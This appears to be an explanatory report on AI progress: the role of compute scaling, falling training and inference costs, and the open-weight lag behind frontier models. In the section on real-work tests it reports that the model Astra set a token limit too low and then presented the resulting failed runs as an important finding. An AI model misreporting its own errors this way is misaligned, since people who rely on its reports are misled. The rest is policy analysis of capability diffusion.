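A 40-fold increase in compute would add about 14 points. Astra scores 43 points above GPT-4, so about two-thirds of the gain would come from other causes. The estimate is rough. The individual Llama families it is based on give between 10 and 17 points, but even 17 would be well under half of the 43-point gain.

By the same calculation, 1,000 times more compute with unchanged methods adds about 27 ECI points, with a range of 19 to 32. That is slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or two years of progress at the current rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, 27 points would make the time horizon about 40 times longer, for example increasing it from one hour to a working week.

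Much of the remaining gain came from teaching models to reason. Since September 2024, the best models without reasoning have improved by 6 ECI points a year, less than half the rate of the best models overall. Agents can also run for hours, testing programs and correcting their mistakes, and training compute doesn't include any of that work. Better data and more efficient methods account for some of the rest.

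AI may now be causing part of the improvement in methods. METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that share very uncertain.

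Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. METR noted that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

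### Suleyman's agents and today's

In 2023, Suleyman was worried about models two to four orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4. Astra falls just short of that range in training compute but is probably well within it in effective compute, so today's best models should resemble at least the lower end of what he had in mind.

AI models can act as well as talk. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a small programmable keyboard into a games console. The tester knew of no public instructions for doing so. The model read the code of the two apps that control the device, worked out how to set the lights and read the joystick, and wrote six games that ran on the first attempt. Asked to launch a business, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sales staff about upcoming park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments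 to find the projects. The article rates the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, with important gaps.

Models look less capable in tests on paid or professional work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. Fable 5.1 and Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece, so the score does not mean that the models could take over 65% of the work.

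A careful researcher would have noticed one of Astra's mistakes. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow, but it drew a chart too crowded to read easily.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores. None met the standard for an employee. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful.

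A third measure, the Remote Labor Index, is the share of real freelance projects, in fields from architecture to audio, that an agent completes at least as well as the professional a client paid to do them. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best agent's share rose about sixfold, from 2.5% when the index began to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The agent still falls short of the professional on about five projects in six.

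Data from inside the AI companies shows the largest gap between predicted and actual performance. Naam reports that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart would predict tasks 33 to 41 times longer. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the task, while an expert who knows the code may finish up to ten times faster.

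The agents that Suleyman described in 2023 exist, but they need supervision for most professional work and fall short of the nearly human-level agents in his 2026 essay. Current models come closest to that level in work such as programming, where a computer can check each step, and do worst in work that requires judging what is worth doing.

### Diminishing returns

Under the scaling law, returns to compute diminish. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, so the second increase achieves less than the first and requires ten times as much additional compute. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times more compute with the refitted constants and 88 times more with the original ones. OpenAI's choice to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 is consistent with these diminishing returns.

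The gains from reinforcement learning could also diminish as it takes up a growing share of compute, so *metr time horizons now 10x year* expected the growth of time horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, but Naam finds one in real work. He writes that the length of task OpenAI's models could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied.

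People who expect scaling to keep paying off answer that loss is the wrong thing to measure. Imagine a task as a series of steps, where one uncorrected error ruins the result. If the chance of such an error at each step is e, a model completes n steps with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, and it reaches 50% at about:

n ≈ 0.69/e

A model with a 1% error rate per step can finish 69-step tasks half the time. At 0.1%, it can finish 693-step tasks just as often. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy looks small on a test of single steps, but it lets the model finish tasks ten times longer.

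This shows how small gains could have large effects, but not that more compute will produce them. If errors fell only as fast as the reducible loss, a 1,000-fold increase in compute would let models complete tasks about 3.4 times longer, not the 40 times that the ECI suggests. The larger figure requires errors on the steps that matter to fall much faster than the average error in predicting text. They may well do so, since the average includes so many unimportant tokens, but the real-work results suggest that benchmarks also exaggerate the gain.

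METR's study of Anthropic offers more direct evidence against a slowdown. In his blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi takes the study as a sign of rapid progress to come and stresses that METR saw no strongly diminishing returns or other bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration. Infobae is more guarded, reporting that the finding covers only the next 12 months, that METR changed its view of possible obstacles several times during the investigation, and that METR was not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the study is weaker evidence than Zvi suggests.

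Part of the disagreement may be impossible to settle. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for ability with equal units, like degrees Celsius for temperature. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. A five-point rise might bring a breakthrough in one part of a scale and almost nothing in another. If he is right, the shape of a curve on the ECI can't prove that returns are steady or diminishing, and the estimated gain of 27 points from a 1,000-fold increase in compute doesn't show how much more capable models would become.

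It is easier to see when a model becomes good enough for a particular job. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch has since partly automated chart-making in its daily work.

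## How a capability becomes cheaper after it is first reached

The first model with a new ability usually comes from a developer with a very large budget. Others can later train a model with the same ability for less money, because chips deliver more operations per dollar and better methods need fewer operations. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how such falling costs affect who has access to AI.

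### The access effect and the performance effect

In the model, a developer's money buys compute and the compute produces performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars and p is the performance, such as accuracy on a test. The function f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Chips get cheaper and methods get better, so both functions rise over time.

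More efficient training has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance each year, which helps the largest developers too.

Suppose training a model with a new ability costs $500 million at first, and the cost falls 4.5-fold a year. A company with $50 million to spend can reproduce the ability after a year and a half, and a group with $1 million can do so after about four years. But if the original developer is still spending $500 million by then, it can train a model that would have cost $250 billion with the chips and methods it used for the first one.

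Suleyman feared both the proliferation of power and its concentration. Under this model, both can happen at once, and the largest developers will usually be the first to encounter dangerous abilities. Pilz and colleagues consider the time before others catch up critical, because governments and companies can use it to prepare defences. But developers may waste some of that time if they don't test an AI model thoroughly, because they may learn of a dangerous ability only after the public has started using the model.

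### Where the model could fail

Pilz and colleagues start from three simplifying assumptions, and then relax each of them:

- Every developer's budget stays constant.
- Everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods.
- People can use only the models they train themselves.

Leading developers' training budgets have grown greatly. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, the cost of frontier runs still grows 3.5-fold each year. This growth doesn't slow down anyone reproducing an existing ability, but it makes each new ability more expensive at first. If costs fall 4.5-fold a year, a developer with a small, fixed budget has to wait ten months longer for an ability that initially costs 3.5 times as much. The gap between rich and poor developers therefore widens, even though every ability keeps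 getting cheaper.

Access to better methods is also unequal. In 2019 OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and training methods, but in 2023 it published almost none for GPT-4. Other developers have to rediscover such methods, learn them from leaks or hire people who know them. Google, Meta and Amazon also design some of their own chips, and probably pay less for them than outside customers do.

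The assumption that people must train their own models matters most for Suleyman's argument. People can also pay to use a company's model, download one whose developer has published the weights, or steal one. If a developer publishes the weights on the day it finishes training, everyone else can get the model without delay, and the cost of training no longer protects anybody.

Large developers may also lose their lead in some areas. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which the richest developers had almost nothing to gain from more compute while everyone else caught up. Other abilities may never have required a large budget. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, some 3,000 times less than GPT-3. A small laboratory could therefore be the first to build a dangerous biological tool.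 Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general models, a judgement about the technology that does not follow from their equations.

### The cost of training to a fixed capability

If chips and methods improve at steady rates, the cost of reproducing an ability t years after its first appearance is:

C(t) = C₀ / (h × a)^t

A capability that first cost C₀ to reach should cost C₀/(ha)ᵗ after t years, where h and a are the factors by which computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency grow each year. Image recognition provides a rough check. Pilz and colleagues cite research finding that chips' performance per dollar doubled every two years and that the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months. That makes h about 1.41 and a about 2.52, so the cost should fall 3.6-fold a year. Over four years, a training cost of $1,000 would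 fall to about $6, close to the actual $5.

The time until the cost reaches some lower amount, C₁, is:

t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(h × a)

For language models, Epoch AI's figure for chips gives h = 1.49. The table shows how long the cost of an ability would take to fall from $500 million to each of three smaller budgets.

| Efficiency gain per year | Yearly fall in training cost | Time to $50 million | Time to $1 million | Time to $10,000 |
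|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 times | 5.8 years | 15.6 years | 27 years |
| 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 2.9 years | 7.7 years | 13.5 years |
| 3 times | 4.5 times | 1.5 years | 4.2 years | 7.2 years |
| 6 times | 8.9 times | 1.1 years | 2.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 10 times | 15 times | 0.9 years | 2.3 years | 4.0 years |
| 20 times | 30 times | 0.7 years | 1.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 60 times | 89 times | 0.5 years | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |

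The date when a small developer can afford the capability depends far more on how fast efficiency grows than on the developer's exact budget. If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, a developer with $1 million can afford the capability 16 months sooner. Doubling the budget to $2 million, with efficiency still growing threefold a year, saves less than six months. At the highest rates, even large disagreements about efficiency matter little, since growth of 60 times a year instead of 20 brings the date forward by only about five months.

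It is not obvious which row applies to a small developer. The highest rates come from developers catching up with an earlier model, as a small developer would be. But some of those developers were large companies, and Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the gain from better methods appears only in large training runs. Two to four years seems a reasonable range for the cost to fall to $1 million.

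The formula covers only the cost of the final training run. A small developer would also have to pay for engineers, data and failed experiments. If these multiplied its costs by ten, it would have to wait another year and a half at the threefold rate, or ten months at the tenfold rate. The last column is the least reliable, because it extends recent trends a long way and some abilities may need a model that nobody can train for $10,000.

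### The price of using a model

Most people who want to use a capability will never train a model. They pay for each answer or run a model someone else trained. The cost of using a model follows a separate trend from the cost of training one, and researchers have measured it better because AI companies publish their prices.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date since 2023 on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of science questions called GPQA Diamond, chess puzzles and puzzles from an unfamiliar game. The costs depend on both the price of each token and the number of tokens a model uses. On average, the cost of a given score fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and seven- to tenfold in the games.

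*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) illustrates the trend with GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about $0.30 a question. (Random guessing scores 0% on this scale, so 75% means about 81% of answers were correct.) Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop in price.

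The price fall in that example was steeper than average, and part of it was a business decision. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July 2026, according to *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). The dates suggest that Roodman and Bye used the new price. At the old price, the fall would have been about 145-fold. OpenAI attributed the cut to greater efficiency, but prices also depend on competition and how much profit or loss a company will accept.

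Better chips explain only a small part of the trend. If they deliver 1.49 times more computation per dollar each year, everything else must contribute a factor of nearly nine. Developers also make smaller models and serve them more efficiently by storing parameters with fewer bits and processing many customers' requests together.

The price falls fastest when an ability is new. Roodman and Bye report that prices initially fall by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year), slowing to 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) after two years. If the yearly rate slows steadily between those points, a task that cost $100 at first would cost about 28 cents after two years and 6 cents after three. One possible reason is that the first company to offer an ability can charge a premium until competitors arrive, but Roodman and Bye did not test this.

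### Why estimates of falling prices disagree

Epoch AI earlier estimated that the yearly fall in price was between ninefold and 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price per token fell much more slowly, halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. These estimates are hard to compare because they hold different things constant.

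| Estimate | What stays the same | Yearly change in price |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Score on a test | 13 times cheaper |
| Earlier estimate by Epoch AI | Level of performance | 9 to 900 times cheaper |
| Du, economy models | Place in the market | 1.9 times cheaper |
| Du, mid-tier models | Place in the market | 1.6 times cheaper |

An economy model in 2026 can do far more than one in 2023, so someone who buys the same kind of product each year sees a modest fall in price and a large rise in quality. A buyer who needs only a fixed level of ability can save much more by switching to cheaper models as they reach that level.

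Customers who always want the best model may see no saving. The cost of running frontier models on benchmarks has risen several-fold a year because newer models write many more tokens before they answer. These extra tokens can stop the price of a completed task from falling even while the price per token keeps falling. On GPQA Diamond, about half the improvement in scores over time has accompanied higher spending, so scores at a fixed cost have improved only about half as fast as raw scores.

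For misuse, the price of a fixed ability is usually the more relevant figure, because an attacker whose model is good enough to help with a particular attack doesn't need next year's better one. Roodman's estimate may be too high for this purpose. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese report on the study, lists some of the study's limitations: developers may train models specifically for the tests, a good score does not guarantee useful work, and real users don't keep switching to the cheapest model. An attack also involves failed attempts and checking the results, whose costs may fall more slowly than the price of an answer.

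A capability can still be controlled after its price falls, because OpenAI can block Luna's users. Blocking them stops being effective once they can run an equally good model on their own hardware.

### Smaller models and home computers

Home users benefit most when models shrink, because a model's parameters have to fit in their computer's memory. In 2023, Suleyman gave the example of models with 1.5 to 2 billion parameters that had GPT-3-like abilities. His example implies that the size required for those abilities had fallen about 100-fold in a little over three years, or about fourfold a year.

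Other comparisons suggest a faster pace. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored over 60% on the knowledge test MMLU in April 2022. Two years later, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini did the same with 3.8 billion parameters, 142 times fewer. That rate is close to the one in the *densing law*, a proposed trend in which ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, or grows about 11-fold a year. Researchers measure ability per parameter by estimating how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's performance, then dividing by the number the given model has.

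PaLM is a poor starting point, though, because Chinchilla had also passed 60% a few days earlier with only 70 billion parameters. Phi-3-mini was 18 times smaller than Chinchilla, which implies a 4.3-fold reduction a year, close to Suleyman's example. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the earlier model was. Part of the saving for users also comes from developers training small models on extra text.

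At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, a model with N parameters needs about N/2 bytes of memory, plus some working space. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, has 32 gigabytes (GB). That is too little for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which needs 36 GB, but more than enough for the later and better Qwen3-30B-A3B, which needs only 15 GB. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 16 such cards.

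In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. That lag is much shorter than the two to four years that might pass before a small developer could train an equivalent model for $1 million, because a larger company pays to train the open model and then publishes it.

The measured delay may be an underestimate for some dangerous abilities. Developers of small models have a strong incentive to tune them for well-known tests, and small models can store fewer rare facts. An attacker who needs obscure technical knowledge may therefore have to wait longer than the delay measured on general benchmarks, unless the model can look the information up.

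### How reasoning models could slow the spread

Reasoning models add a cost that smaller models don't remove. A company pays for training once and can spread that cost over millions of users, but every long answer costs extra. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this makes recent progress more expensive than it looks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* summarises his argument that reinforcement learning lets models do harder tasks largely by helping them make good use of longer outputs. Each new user of such an ability must pay for those outputs.

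Someone with a single graphics card has to wait longest. For each token it produces, the card has to read every parameter the model uses. An RTX 5090 can read about 1.8 trillion bytes a second, so a 15 GB model that uses all its parameters for every token can produce at most about 120 tokens a second in a single conversation. A short answer takes a few seconds, but an agent that needs ten million tokens to finish a job would run for about 23 hours. If it succeeds only once in ten attempts, the user would wait about ten days on average. A company with thousands of chips can make all the attempts at once. Models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B shorten the wait because they use only about a tenth of their parameters for each token.

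Hardware also limits how many agents can run at once. In the October 2026 edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Elliot Stewart reports an estimate by Jason Li of Epoch AI that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents based on frontier models, or almost two billion based on cheaper ones. A frontier agent therefore needs roughly 11 to 60 times as much hardware as a cheaper one. That difference would matter more to an attacker who needs thousands of agents than to someone who needs one.

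Epoch AI replies to Ord that the cost of any fixed capability falls fast, even when it depends on long outputs. If reasoning makes a task 100 times more expensive, and the price falls 13-fold a year, the task reaches a given price about 22 months later than it would have without the extra cost. At the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year, the delay is three years. Hardware is also improving for this kind of work. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power had grown 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

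Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, found more direct evidence against a lasting slowdown. It measured growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, counting only runs below a certain cost relative to human work. The doubling time was similar under every cost limit, and was around three months even under the strictest. The analysis may overstate the models' performance, since they may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Still, if completing longer tasks had depended mainly on higher spending, a strict cost limit should have slowed the growth.

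Inference already costs too little to be an obstacle to some attacks, such as the $24 cyberattacks in the study that MIRI cites. The cost is more likely to delay attacks that need weeks of work by an agent or many repeated attempts. Even then, a person who has the model's weights can rent data-centre chips by the hour instead of relying on a gaming card.

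## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Renting chips to run a model is only useful to someone who has its weights. When a developer publishes the weights, others can run the model without paying to train it. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. At 35% utilisation, that is about 4.7 million H100-hours, or roughly $9 million at $2 an hour per chip. Moonshot also had to pay for staff and failed experiments.

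Once a model's weights are published, neither its developer nor any government can switch off the copies on other people's computers. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. The next day the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, announced GLM 5.2, whose weights anyone can download.

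What matters, then, is how soon after the frontier someone publishes a comparable model. Suleyman expected it to take two to three years.

### Measuring the lag

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for the period since January 2023. For each day in the 2026 analysis, Edwards and Emberson took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date, so it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops.

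The phrase "not significantly better" makes the test lenient. ECI scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is five months older, scores 153.5, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that K2.6 may count as having caught up. If the open model must score higher outright, the average lag rises from four months to six.

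The gap in scores also suggests a longer lag. The best open model was 8 ECI points behind on average, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The frontier rises by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Suleyman's estimate was closer to the truth when he made it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The lag shrank when reasoning models arrived. The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024.

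The lag was short again in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM 5.2 matched the Artificial Analysis index score of a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of leading Chinese open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

The gap seems to have grown since. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate from Mozilla of three to six months, and a later Epoch AI report that puts GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2, which scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. In June the equivalent scores were 60 and 51. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, which may explain part of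 the increase.

### Do benchmarks flatter open models?

The questions in many benchmarks are public, so a developer can train a model to do well on them, deliberately or not. Private benchmarks use secret questions. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared the two, and Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. An American government study from May found a similar gap.

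Some of the difference may come from how people run the private tests. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often use an open model through an outside hosting company rather than its developer. If the host runs the model badly, the model scores lower than it should. *How far behind are open models*, which appears to present the same analysis as Ihle's, raises this possibility but still concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

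Epoch AI's own tests also show a longer lag on less familiar tasks. Its *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months at finding mistakes in photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Comparing release dates introduces a second bias, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, whereas Chinese developers tend to publish quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the measured lag for this reason. The adjustment matters for comparing laboratories, but less for assessing misuse, since outsiders can't use an unreleased model.

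| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open models with the frontier, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | The same, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb | GLM 5.2 at its release in June 2026 | 3.4 |
| Tom's Hardware | GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |
| Hindustan Times | Chinese models with American ones, private tests | 8 to 10 |
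| *Suleyman's forecast of 2023* | Open models with the frontier | 24 to 36 |

Open-weight models probably trail the frontier by more than four months on abilities their developers have not tuned them for, and six to ten months seems more realistic. Even ten months is less than half of Suleyman's lower figure.

### The lag in compute

The compute gap equivalent to a time lag is the factor by which the largest training runs grow while open models catch up. If those runs grow fivefold a year, a lag of t years equals a factor of 5^t. The last column also accounts for better methods, using the earlier estimate that effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

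| Lag | Growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 6 months | 2.2 times | 3.9 times |
| 10 months | 3.8 times | 9.5 times |
| 2 years | 25 times | 225 times |
| 3 years | 125 times | about 3,400 times |

With the lag Suleyman gave, open models would have stayed 10 to 100 times behind the frontier in training compute. The measured lag is shorter, and an open model now matches a frontier model from when the largest training runs used about half as much compute as they do today.

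Open developers use far less compute than the conversion suggests. Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher on the ECI than Grok 4, which xAI had released six and a half months earlier. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 took 86 times as much compute to train. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison because Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. GPT-5 scores less than two points above K2.5 and took about 11 times the compute, though the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative. K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 and used about a quarter of the training compute.

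### How unequal the compute is

Chinese companies now publish most of the leading open-weight models, so the compute gap depends largely on China's supply of chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that, since 2022, the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and cost $6.4 billion. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch measured the site's cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and inferred the power supply from that. Epoch then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside, and checked the power figure against the site's substation and backup generators.

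Xataka gives Horinger's capacity as 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest site in the world. Epoch's November update lists Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and by that figure Horinger's share would be closer to 5%. China is short of chips rather than electricity. It can't make enough of Huawei's chips, which also do less work per watt than Nvidia's latest ones.

The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. It also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte in 2028. Together, these figures imply that Huawei will produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would still reach only about 11%.

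Even so, Horinger is more than big enough to train today's open models. At 35% utilisation and with 16-bit arithmetic, it could repeat Kimi K2.5's training run in two and a half days. But developers need most of their compute for work other than final training runs. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and they also have customers to serve. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined.

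### From a 16-fold gap to six months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how long the lag should be with this much less compute. It finds that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, and that this should put them 13 months ahead, ChinaTalk reports. The relation can be written as:

lag in years = ln R / ln G

R is the leader's advantage in compute, and G is the yearly growth of effective compute. If R is 16, a lag of 13 months requires G to be about 13, close to the 15 used in the table above. But the observed lag is only about six and a half months, which is what a fourfold advantage would produce at the same growth rate. Followers must be making up the remaining factor of four somehow.

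Followers can quickly copy methods that the leaders have shown to work. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took a tenth of the compute used to train o1, although the o1 figure is a rough guess. DeepSeek has also invented widely admired ways of saving compute.

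Epoch AI doubts that this explains much of the factor of four. American companies can copy DeepSeek's published methods just as easily and can test more ideas of their own. They also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs.

A frontier developer has no stronger model to learn from, so it relies on reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute. American companies now spend more than half their compute on this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can use distillation, which means training its own model to imitate the stronger model's successful answers. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

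Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, has limits. In Epoch AI's comparison, R1 scored 71.5% on the science test GPQA, while versions of Qwen2.5 distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Distillation also doesn't fully replace reinforcement learning, so trailing developers still need training tasks and the systems to run them. Epoch guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it.

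Most of the documented cases of distillation come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. In February 2026 it reported 16 million exchanges with its Claude models by three Chinese developers, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. A report in September raised the total to more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million of those to a single campaign by Alibaba, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. China's government has rejected the American accusations, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. If Anthropic is right, the amounts are large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens, while about four billion are enough to distil R1.

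IFP attributes about half of the 13 months to distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft likewise told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. Both figures are uncertain, and IFP's is based on a few experiments, such as those with R1. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the lag has been too steady for independent innovation to explain. That argument is weak because, in the formula, the lag stays constant whenever R and G do, with or without copying.

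Some Chinese developers also see distillation as a trap. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. One report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. Another said Zhang thought copying Claude could keep narrowing ByteDance's gap with it but would rarely put ByteDance ahead.

**Smuggled and rented chips.** IFP estimates that smuggled chips make up a fifth of China's AI compute and that chips Chinese companies rent abroad make up nearly a quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. China reported buying $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in the 15 months to June 2025, at prices typical of AI servers, but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Elliot Stewart of Epoch AI calls this discrepancy consistent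 with smuggling but not proof of it. The 16-fold gap already includes both smuggled and rented chips and would be wider without them, so they don't help to explain the factor of four.

Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would gain all its abilities at once. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. ChinaTalk lists theft by spies as one possible channel but gives no example. Theft would shorten the open-weight lag only if the thief published the model, and a government that stole one would have good reason to keep it secret.

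### Why companies give models away

Open release earns little money directly, because anyone can host a published model and compete with its developer. Six leading Chinese AI companies, most of which publish models, have combined annualised revenue from AI of $11 billion, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Company | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
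| ByteDance | $4.0 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1.0 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1.0 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

These figures come from a study by Anson Ho and Cheryl Wu, which Stewart summarises. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* also links the low revenue to open release, though these companies have far fewer users than OpenAI too.

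The two kinds of company have different reasons to publish model weights. Alibaba can fund AI with profits from its other businesses and keep its strongest models for paying customers. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's own service. Startups such as Moonshot and Zhipu lose money and need a steady flow of impressive models to attract investors. A free model brings them attention and users they couldn't afford to buy. It also appeals to foreign customers who worry that the US government might cut off access to an American model, as it did with Fable 5.

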